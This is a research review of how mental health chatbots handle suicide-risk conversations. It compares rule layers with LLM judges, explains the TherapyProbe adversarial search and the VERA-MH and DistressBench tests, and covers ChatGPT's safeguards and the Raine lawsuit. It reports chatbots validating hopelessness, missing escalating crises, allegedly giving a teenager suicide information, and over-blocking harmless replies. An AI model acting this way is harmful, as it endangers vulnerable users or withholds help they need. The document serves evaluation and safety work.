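The judge's worst error was marking the required number as missing in 55 of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered yes for 54 of them. The model could find the number but didn't use that information when it applied the rule. Letting the judge write out its reasoning only reduced the errors from 55 to 54.

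The rule layer can't make this mistake because it uses code to search for the digits. The judge didn't have the result of that search, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. A developer who prefers a judge could add the same search and overrule any demand for a number that is already there. When Lyu and colleagues applied this correction to the judge's verdicts and used the rule layer's code to turn them into outcomes, agreement rose only to 41.5%, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

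Reasoning made more difference to the rule against reinforcing harm. The judge found 106 violations without reasoning and 35 with it. The first author reviewed 20 of the 106 and found that 19 contained neither a numeric target nor any approval of the behaviour. The main comparison therefore used a weaker judge than a careful developer would. A strict format similarly lowers a model's accuracy when it leaves no room for reasoning.

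The judge raised clearly fewer false alarms than the rule layer. The rule layer required a crisis number for 48% of the messages that didn't need one, compared with 28% for the judge, and it blocked 22 of 50 replies to apparently harmless messages. Each method missed two of the 13 violations in the test, but with so few violations, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 42%.

The rule layer blocks some replies because it checks their wording literally. A reply fails the crisis rule if it names another helpline or tells the user to call a crisis line without giving the number. In this dataset, no reply from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 4 Scout included 988 or 911, and the layer blocked 84% and 75% of their replies, respectively. 988 and 911 are American numbers, so a chatbot that gave a British user the right helpline would fail every time unless someone replaced the list and the search.

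Neither method is a safe choice on this evidence. Lyu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which LLM judges overrated replies to mental health questions and missed many of the safety problems that professionals had found. That is a reason to distrust a judge's low alarm rate, but the rule layer's high alarm rate is still unacceptable.

### The price of failing closed

The rule layer is fail-closed. It treats an uncertain crisis signal as present, uncertain distress or impairment as high, an uncertain context as self-harm, and a referral as missing if it's unclear whether the reply contains one.

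Suppose the model can't determine whether the user who had lost their job meant the job search or life in general by "nothing works". The program then counts acute distress as present, which raises the severity from moderate to crisis. The reply now needs a crisis number, which it doesn't have, so the program discards the whole reply instead of adding a line to it.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the rules were overly cautious on 500 borderline health prompts that they had not used to develop them. The prompts came from a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. It consists of rewritten toxic prompts that at least four of seven safety filters classified as harmless. Llama wrote a reply to each prompt, and the researchers scored the same 500 replies before and after revising their system.

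The revision combined the trainees' decisions about the rules with a reworded prompt for the model that extracts the facts. It made self-injury a reason to require a crisis number, narrowed the definition of acute distress, and counted impairment only when it was linked to the person's mental state. The revision seemed worthwhile on the trainees' labelled messages. The share of non-crisis messages that the system correctly left alone rose from 28% to 61%, while the share of crisis messages it caught fell from 94% to 83% (from 17 to 15 of 18).

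On the 500 borderline prompts, however, the number of blocked replies rose from 30 (6%) to 80 (16%). The researchers could find the cause by combining old and new parts. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome. Applying the old rules to the new facts produced 74 blocks, so the reworded prompt accounted for 44 of the 50 extra blocks.

Most of the problems came from the narrower definition of acute distress. In 56 exchanges, the model returned "undetermined" for whether the definition applied, in a format the program couldn't read. A repair routine fixed the format without changing the answer, and the fail-closed policy turned all 56 into crisis blocks. Constrained decoding would have prevented the format error, but the model could still have returned "undetermined". The program blocked only 5.4% of the other 444 exchanges.

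The layer added a referral line to 364 of the 500 replies without blocking them, and left only 56 unchanged. In 359 of the 364, it added the line because the model couldn't grade distress or impairment. Many of these "undetermined" grades may reflect an unclear instruction, because the prompt doesn't say what to answer when a message contains no evidence either way. For example, someone who asks a general health question may never mention how well they are coping. If the model answers "none", nothing happens, but if it answers "undetermined", the program assumes that the person is severely impaired.

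The researchers then applied two other policies to the same facts.

| What the program does with an undetermined fact | Replies kept | Of which unchanged | Replies blocked | Exchanges sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the cautious value | 420 | 56 | 80 | 0 |
| Assumes a value that triggers no rule | 476 | 471 | 24 | 0 |
| Sends the exchange to a person | 56 | Not reported | 13 | 431 |

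Human review would be unworkable at this volume, since staff would have to read 86% of the exchanges. Ignoring undetermined facts scores far better in the table, but these prompts can show only the downside of caution. They were chosen for the benchmark because most filters judged them harmless, so they contain few emergencies for a cautious policy to catch. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence on whether failing closed catches crises that the alternatives would miss.

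The policy began as a programming default, not a choice by the trainees. The researchers later showed them its drawbacks and offered alternatives, and in August 2026 both trainees decided to keep it. Their decision is understandable given how serious a missed crisis could be, but they had to decide without knowing how many crises the policy would catch.

Varying the policy by fact may work better than using one policy for all 16, though nobody has tested this. The program could treat an undetermined crisis signal as present and missing evidence about sleep, work or friendships as "none". That would remove most of the extra referral lines while keeping the caution for crisis signals, where it matters most. It would not fix the 56 crisis blocks, which need a clearer definition of acute distress.

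Ignoring undetermined facts would have changed only two outcomes in the 294 exchanges used to compare the layer with the judge. Almost all of the layer's 39 false crisis alarms must therefore have come from facts that the model reported with confidence.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the layer "is not ready for deployment to users", mainly because it left so few of the borderline replies unchanged.

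### What a traceable error is worth

The researchers argue that the rule layer's errors are easier to find and fix. They could trace the extra blocks to one definition in one prompt because the system stores its facts separately from its rules. When a judge wrongly demands a crisis number, developers can change its instructions and retest it, but they have no stored fact to correct.

The separation also gives clinicians a clear role. During the pilot, the trainees disagreed most about when a reply needs a crisis resource because, as one message showed, they hadn't settled whether "harm to self" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One of them decided that it did, and the programmers added a condition to the rule. When the researchers added the same decision to the judge's instructions, the judge didn't apply it, or applied it differently, in 36 exchanges where the layer applied it.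 The layer may have been wrong about some of those, since its model tended to detect self-harm too often, but the researchers could list which exchanges to check.

The record helps a health service that has to explain a decision after something goes wrong, but it is less useful to the person whose reply the system blocked. It shows which facts led to the verdict, not whether they were true, and no study has tested whether such records help an independent reviewer find errors. The layer also took fourteen seconds, more than three times as long as the judge. That is a long wait in a text conversation, especially for someone in distress.

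The clinical basis is narrow too. The two trainees disagreed on at least one label for more than half of the 94 messages. In 52 cases the researchers used the more experienced trainee's label, and that trainee's written answers also settled the four open questions about the rules. Much of the "clinician-led" work therefore rests on one trainee's judgement. Using the other trainee's labels didn't reverse any of the main conclusions, but a larger panel might have written different rules. Lyu and colleagues warn against treating their rules as broadly agreed clinical judgement.

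### Rules that cover a whole conversation

Lyu and colleagues tested only single exchanges, which leaves out much of what a protocol requires. For example, a user might mention suicidal thoughts, then change the subject after the chatbot asks a sensible follow-up question. Ten messages later, the chatbot says goodbye without ever having offered a crisis line. A program that checked only the final exchange would miss this failure because that exchange contains no sign of danger.

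A rule for this case has to refer to earlier messages. Cohen, Havelund and colleagues presented a system for such rules, TemporalGuard, in July 2026. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, explains that TemporalGuard treats a conversation as a sequence of steps, turns each message into simple true-or-false statements, and checks them against rules in past-time temporal logic. This is ordinary logic with added terms such as "previously" and "since". If each message is one step and S stands for "since", the rule about saying goodbye could be:

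goodbye → not (no crisis resource S disclosure)

The part in brackets is true if the user has disclosed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot has not provided a crisis resource since then. While it is true, the chatbot may not say goodbye. A program doesn't need to reread the conversation to check this, because it can store the answer in a single variable:

```python
if is_disclosure(message):
    waiting = True                 # stays true through later messages
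if has_crisis_resource(reply):
    waiting = False
if waiting and is_goodbye(reply):
    hold_back(reply)
```

The survey gives "No silent failure in crisis mode" as an example of a rule that fits this logic. However, the logic can't count, so it can't require false alarms to stay below a certain rate over a recent period. That would need a richer logic or an ordinary counter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which applies temporal logic to the plans of AI agents, distinguishes TemporalGuard from systems that check a complete plan in advance. TemporalGuard can only judge the conversation up to the present, which suits a chatbot because nobody can plan what the user will write.

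Dividing the work between a model and a logic program may help more in long conversations than it did for single exchanges. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) had a language model label the events in a record and a program check their order. Even with small models as labellers, this matched or beat judges based on the most capable models. The judges did worse as events moved further apart and the number of rules grew. This is consistent with Lyu's less favourable result, because applying a rule to one exchange requires little tracking of events. The main difficulty there is interpreting the words, which both methods leave to a model. In a long conversation, tracking events also becomes hard, and ordinary code does it without error.

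Temporal rules have worked best where a program can observe the events directly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% compliance with rules about which action must come before another, for agents that use software tools. A program can record each function an agent calls, but it has to interpret a user's words to tell whether they have disclosed suicidal thoughts. One missed disclosure would leave `waiting` false for the rest of the conversation.

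Two other groups have applied formal methods to mental health conversations. Lyu and colleagues report that Yampaka, Noolek and Chunhapran (2026) represent a conversation as a finite series of states and use a model checker, a program that explores the possible paths through those states, to look for breaches of ethical requirements. The requirements come from experts' lists of risks. Unlike Lyu's approach, this one covers several turns, but it doesn't prove that the requirements are consistent with one another.

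Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, built a statistical model of therapy sessions from transcripts and used it to estimate how often a session would meet certain goals. One goal was for the patient to end in a fairly positive mood. A simulated therapist achieved this in about 20% to 29% of sessions by always choosing the most cheering response, 17% to 26% by choosing at random, and 10% to 19% by following the habits of the counsellors in the transcripts. Because random choice scored higher than the real counsellors' habits, the goal may be a poor measure of therapy. The researchers acknowledge that improving a patient's mood may not be a therapist's only aim. Their system is an early prototype for analysing sessions and doesn't yet control a chatbot's replies.

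Lyu and colleagues plan to extend their rules to whole conversations, where failing closed could cause more problems. In a single exchange, an undetermined fact affects only one reply. But with a rule like the one about saying goodbye, one ambiguous message would set `waiting` to true, and it would stay true until the chatbot gave a crisis number, even if the user's later messages made it clear that they were safe. A clinician would ask what the user had meant and then move on. To do the same, the program would need another rule to define which answers are clear enough to reset the variable, and a language model would have to interpret those answers too.

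## Tests of crisis responses over whole conversations

Developers have tested most of these safeguards themselves, often on one message at a time. Outside researchers have mostly tested general-purpose language models with no rule layer or inserted protocol. Their results show how much of a crisis protocol a model follows by itself, and so how much a runtime constraint would have to add. Developers replace their models every few months, so older results may no longer hold.

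### Single messages

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The questions covered five levels of risk. According to HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots directly answered a very high-risk one. The chatbots barely distinguished between the levels in between. The odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between high-risk and very low-risk questions.

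Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, describes this middle range as the main weakness. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth. If ChatGPT answered 60% of a set of questions directly, Claude would answer about 75% and Gemini about 12%. Gemini's caution isn't necessarily safer, because someone who asks how to help a suicidal friend needs an answer.

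Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 chatbots, including apps sold for mental health support, a short series of messages based on the C-SSRS in which the user's risk increased. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) reports that none met the full standard for a crisis response. About half met a looser standard. Pichowicz called for safety standards and regulation, according to Scienceline.

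A larger study, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), collected more than 2,000 real messages from 12 public datasets, sorted them into six types of crisis, and rated models' replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. The first version tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout, and the final version, from 2026, tested five models. The models handled explicit disclosures fairly reliably. They did worse when the danger was indirect or ambiguous, and they often gave stock replies that ignored what the person had written.

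### TherapyProbe

A person in danger may reveal it only gradually, which a test with one message can't reproduce. Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026), in *TherapyProbe*, built a program that searches for conversations in which a chatbot fails. They ran it on three small open models made for mental health: MentalLaMA-13B, Mental Health Mistral-7B and ChatCounselor. First they sent each model 50 direct crisis messages. The models gave suitable crisis resources in 92%, 88% and 85% of cases. (The last figure must be approximate, since 85% of 50 is not a whole number.)

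In the search, another language model plays a patient. On each turn it picks one of six strategies, such as seeking reassurance, showing doubt or disclosing something serious. It also keeps running estimates of the patient's distress, trust and willingness to open up, which change with the quality of the chatbot's replies. Over 12 turns there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible sequences of strategies. The program can't try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing software:

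1. It picks a promising point in the conversations it has tried so far.
2. The patient model and the chatbot continue from there.
3. A third model, the failure detector, looks for six types of failure. A missed crisis earns 1.0 points and the mildest types earn 0.4.
4. The program credits the points to every choice that led to the failure, then starts again.

The usual formula for how promising a choice is has two parts:

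promise = average points so far + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of times the program has reached this point in the conversation, n is the number of times it has tried this choice there, and c is a constant. The first part favours choices that have already led to failures. The second favours choices the program has rarely tried, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure.

The search found 67 different paths to failure, and each chatbot had at least 20.

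| Type of failure | MentalLaMA | Mistral | ChatCounselor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with hopeless thoughts without offering another view | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Misses a growing crisis | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Replies become mechanical | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Encourages dependence or false intimacy | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Gives harmful advice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Loses the user's trust through repeated small lapses | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

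In the most common type, the user expresses despair and the chatbot replies that the feeling is understandable. The user feels heard and reveals more, and the chatbot sympathises again. After 12 to 15 turns the user is more hopeless than at the start, and the chatbot has suggested nothing. Each reply would pass a check if judged alone, as Tessa's praise would have.

The 67 paths show that a deliberate search can find failures, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them. Choosing the patient's strategies at random still found 29 paths with the same computing budget, so the failures can't be very rare in these models.

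Some of the 67 may not be real failures. On conversations that people had labelled, 82% of the detector's alarms about missed crises and 64% of its alarms about mechanical replies were correct. At those rates, about 49 of the 67 would be real. The true number could be lower, because the search looks for conversations that the detector scores highly, including those it scores wrongly. Three mental health practitioners read 12 of the transcripts and, for ten of them, agreed on whether there was a problem. Three general-purpose models (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-2) also missed crises that the user disclosed indirectly, but all six models are small and old by 2026 standards.

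### VERA-MH

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a standard test that anyone can run on a chatbot. It covers only suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to play the users and another to judge the conversations. Of the 100 user profiles, 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. Each simulated user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

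The judge rates five things: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and keeps to the limits of an AI. It doesn't choose the ratings itself. It answers up to 35 narrow questions about the conversation, most of them yes or no, and the answers determine the ratings. In outline:

```python
for dimension in RUBRIC:
    rating[dimension] = "best practice"
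    for question in dimension.questions:        # most serious first
        if judge(question, conversation) == "yes":
            rating[dimension] = question.severity
            break
```

A "yes" means the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important. The worst rating is "high potential for harm" and the middle one is "suboptimal". Because the loop stops at the first "yes", a developer can see which question the chatbot failed, but not whether it would have failed later ones.

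In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the judge with clinicians on an earlier version that had only ten user profiles. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and three clinicians rated each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the judge and their majority view was 0.81.

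That is good agreement for such a difficult subject, but when the clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst, because a different answer to one question can change a rating completely. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges missed 15% to 23% of the cases that the clinicians had rated as potentially harmful. Developers can therefore rely on the judge more to compare chatbots than to confirm that a particular conversation was safe.

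Spring Health, which sells mental health care to employers and health plans, co-led the development of VERA-MH and paid for the validation. All ten authors work for the company and own shares in it, and the six clinicians also worked for it. Clinicians trained in the same organisation may agree with one another more than outside clinicians would. The code, conversations and ratings are public, so others can check them.

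In May 2026, Belli and colleagues applied the 100-profile version to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They chart 20 shares for each model but give no overall score, and acknowledge that this makes models hard to compare. Spring Health uses a single score for its own product, an assistant that helps people prepare for their first therapy session. Mathew, in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, says the assistant scored 76 out of 100 at first, higher than general-purpose chatbots, and 82 after the company studied the assistant's failures and changed its protocols.

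The improvement may well be real, since tests are meant to find failures. But the evaluation was not independent, because the company helped write the test and then revised its product in response to the results. Belli and colleagues warn that developers could tune a chatbot to the fixed profiles. Spring Health also has a commercial interest in the comparison, having publicised other chatbots' weaknesses in *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026).

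### DistressBench

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reported matching results the same month, so it is almost certainly the study behind the article. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, then revised a checklist that a language model had drafted for each conversation.

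Each item on a checklist has a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each item, and the score is:

score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

A reply can get a high score despite a serious omission. If a checklist has a total weight of 120 and the crisis line has a weight of 18, a reply that leaves out only the crisis line still scores 85%.

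Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9% and Llama 4 Maverick, in last place, 41.2%. The clinicians' own model answers scored 98.7%, though they had the checklist in front of them. The results by type of item are more informative than the ranking:

| What the reply should do | Middle model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
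| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it is no substitute for a professional | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models are very good at avoiding harmful statements and much worse at taking the steps a protocol requires. The disclaimer figure matters least, because the model that drafted the checklists put disclaimers on every one, whether or not a clinician had thought them necessary there.

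Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every item about recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model missed at least one item about resources, which is probably the finding that TIME reported. The researchers examined 200 of these failures and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service and 94.5% included some route to human help, while the other 5.5% offered no help. This suggests that models offered no help in about 2% of the conversations in which they had met every recognition item (0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019). Most of the other failures were incomplete or too general, such as suggesting a professional when the situation called for a specific service.

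The models seem able to do better. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own deficient reply beside a clinician's, without saying which was which, and the models usually preferred their own. When told which requirement one reply had missed, they could nearly always tell which reply met it. This supports Sword Health's approach of inserting a written protocol. But in 300 conversations where a model had named the omission itself, its rewritten reply corrected it only 53% of the time, so a program should still check the result.

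The researchers worked at Scale AI, which is not entirely independent of the companies it tested. Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places. To test for favouritism, the team replaced all three judges with models from other families or versions, and the top five stayed in the same order. Length is a bigger problem, because a longer reply has more chances to meet an item. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply had 747 words, compared with 320 for the middle model. After a rough correction for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh. Someone in a crisis may not read 747 words, and chatbots lose marks on VERA-MH for giving resources in an overwhelming way.

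The models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single messages. This could mean that they follow protocols less well as a conversation goes on, but the two sets contained different cases, and nearly all the longer conversations had just three user messages. Rein and colleagues gave up trying to measure decline from turn to turn because three clinicians' ratings of individual replies agreed barely more than they would by chance. Sword Health found no significant decline, but also had few long conversations, so it is still unclear whether models get worse as conversations continue.

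### Where the protocol breaks down

A chatbot can miss the risk altogether, most likely when the signs are subtle. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (May 2026) reports that the Seattle company Mpathic tested six major models in 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk showed up indirectly or developed slowly. GeekWire reports that clinicians scored every reply and that Mpathic also works for model developers.

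Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent test in August 2026. It covered 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, and found that recent models respond significantly better to obvious crises. However, *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most models were still too willing to help with creative writing about suicide when the user's distress was apparent. A risk classifier that reads the whole conversation, as Sword Health's does, could help here.

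More often, a model detects the risk but doesn't follow the protocol. In the VERA-MH validation, the GPT-4o judge found no potentially harmful failures to detect risk in the 90 conversations, but it found 45 in which the chatbot never properly asked whether the user was suicidal or safe, and 50 in which it failed to guide the user to suitable help. The clinicians' C-SSRS begins with the question these chatbots left out. A state machine that requires the question could fix this, but a better detector would not.

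The failures that Rein and colleagues examined included 120 longer conversations. In 25 of these, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply. Whether that is a failure depends on the conversation. Repeating a crisis line's number adds little if the user has just said they will call it, but it could matter a great deal if their danger has increased since the chatbot first gave the number. Scoring only the final reply treats both cases alike, whereas VERA-MH counts needless repetition of safety questions as a fault.

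OLMo 2, an open model, is a clearer case. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to assess its replies. The model became less likely to invite users to keep talking as they gave more signs of suicide risk. Under Sword Health's protocol, its model should do the opposite. A rule like the one about saying goodbye could prevent this in some cases.

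Tests pay much less attention to the opposite error, applying a crisis protocol to someone who doesn't need it. Every conversation in DistressBench involves distress, so the test wouldn't penalize a model that recommended a crisis line to everyone. VERA-MH has only ten profiles without risk. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) likewise argues that the field has concentrated on emergencies, and presents a test of ordinary mental health conversations as well. OpenAI makes several of the models that such a test would rank, so outsiders should run it too.

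Safeguards can also respond to the wrong signal. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of runs, apparently because a filter blocked it. The rate was highest, at 34%, in conversations where the user's distress escalated, and under 1% in those about planning suicide. Fable 5.1 returned blanks in only 1.7% of runs. Rein and colleagues used the models through a developer service and could not tell who ran the filter, so people using the Claude app may not have seen the same blanks. Checking for empty replies and sending a fixed crisis message in their place would at least have ensured that the user got a response.

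### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users let researchers test dangerous situations without putting anyone in danger, but it is less certain how closely they resemble real people. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians found the simulated users' problems mostly realistic but their writing only somewhat realistic, partly because they repeated themselves. Bentley and colleagues had instructed the simulated users how openly to discuss their suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. Chatbots are weakest with guarded users, so the test becomes easier if a user who is supposed to be guarded speaks too freely.

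In DistressBench, the user's second and third messages are scripted and stay the same whatever the chatbot writes, so the test can't show whether a cold reply would make the user give up or a kind one would lead them to say more. TherapyProbe's simulated patients do react to the chatbot, but their reactions depend on its designers' assumptions about trust and distress.

Transluce tried to make its 50,000 simulated conversations more realistic by using anonymised patterns that the AI companies supplied from a week of real chats. It also studied how the apps that people use differ from the developer services that most researchers test. VERA-MH excludes banners, pop-ups and handovers to staff by design, so Ash's crisis banner would not raise its score. A model can therefore score poorly even if the product built on it handles crises adequately.

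None of these tests follows a user for weeks or months, although some of the people whose deaths led to lawsuits had used a chatbot for that long. The closest is a small addition to DistressBench, in which trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They recorded at least one serious violation in 18 of the 20 conversations, and the most common was the chatbot going along with the user during a crisis. But the testers were trying to provoke failures. And because they labelled whole conversations, the results don't show when each failure began.

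Tests with simulated users also can't show whether a correct response helps. A real person may ignore a crisis number, call it and hang up, or stop using the chatbot because it keeps asking about suicide. Measuring whether responses help would require following real users, with their consent and with clinicians ready to step in, as the Therabot trial did.

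## ChatGPT: crisis safeguards in a general chatbot and deaths linked to its use

OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a mental health service, but many people use it as one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the two figures to get over 1.35 million people a week. This is a rough estimate because the percentage and the number of users come from different months, and OpenAI warns that its percentage may change materially as its methods improve.

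### Trained replies and added safeguards

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's safeguards as of August 2025. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. When a user expresses suicidal intent, the model should suggest a crisis service: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and an online directory of helplines elsewhere.

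All of this comes from training. OpenAI has also added several runtime constraints, most of them since the summer of 2025.

| Safeguard | In place by | Training or runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses self-harm instructions, responds with empathy, suggests a crisis service | 2023–2025 | Training |
| Classifiers block replies that break the safety rules | August 2025 | Runtime |
| Reminders to take a break in long sessions | August 2025 | Runtime |
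| Alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's | September 2025 | Runtime |
| Moves sensitive conversations to a safer model | October 2025 | Runtime, but the new model's reply depends on its training |
| Alerts to a contact whom an adult user has chosen | May 2026 | Runtime, with human review |
| Notes about danger signs in earlier conversations | May 2026 | Both |

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a router that already chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. This routing works much like the state machines in other systems, except that it determines which model replies rather than what happens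 next.

The chosen-contact feature is the closest thing ChatGPT has to an escalation pathway for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
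3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, ideally within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It doesn't include any of the chat.

An hour is quick for a service this large but slow in an emergency. Cerebral's crisis specialists typically dealt with a message within 13 minutes and could contact the patient themselves.

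The newest safeguard is for users who reveal signs of danger in one conversation and ask for something related in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. The software keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who was never in danger, or could omit an important detail.

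### Why long conversations are harder

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but eventually give an answer that breaks its rules.

Trained behaviour may weaken in a long conversation because an early disclosure has much less influence on the reply than the hundreds of messages that follow it. A classifier that checks each reply should be less affected by length, but OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. In a long conversation, the model could therefore write a harmful reply that the classifier fails to block.

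OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. It didn't explain whether a "reliable" conversation could include one bad reply, which may be enough to do harm when the conversation is about suicide.

### Before and after the updates

OpenAI has published these results for suicide and self-harm:

| Published | What OpenAI measured | Result | Compared with |
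|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Replies in ordinary use | An estimated 65% fewer broke its guidelines | GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| October 2025 | More than 1,000 difficult conversations, scored by software | 91% followed its guidelines, up from 77% | GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| October 2025 | Difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired answers | GPT-4o |
| May 2026 | Long single conversations | Safe responses "improved by 50%" | Before the update |
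| May 2026 | Risk spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe responses improved by 39% | Before the update |

The October results are fairly consistent. A rise from 77% to 91% means failures fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of about 61%, which is close to the 65% estimated for ordinary use. But OpenAI doesn't report how often ChatGPT still fails in ordinary use. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1% of the 1.35 million people in NPR's calculation got a bad reply, that would be 13,500 people a week.

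The 91% isn't an estimate of everyday performance either, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a different panel might have produced a noticeably different score.

The May figures are the newest and the hardest to interpret. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% before the update, since it can't be above 100% now. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of 95% reliability in long conversations unless the May test was much harder. It may well have been, because it used requests that look harmless unless read with the earlier messages.

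Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, got a worse result for ChatGPT with indirect prompts about suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. *Chatbot Safety*, by Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time, compared with 6% for Ash. Slingshot has as much of a stake in that comparison as OpenAI has in its own figures.

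### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and to read about music, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'* (2025). On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI published its statement about long conversations the same day.

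The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide when he asked for it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they also allege it systematically isolated him from the people close to him. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in October, includes claims that OpenAI designed the product defectively and failed to warn of its dangers. It also alleges that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam died. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amendment changed the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

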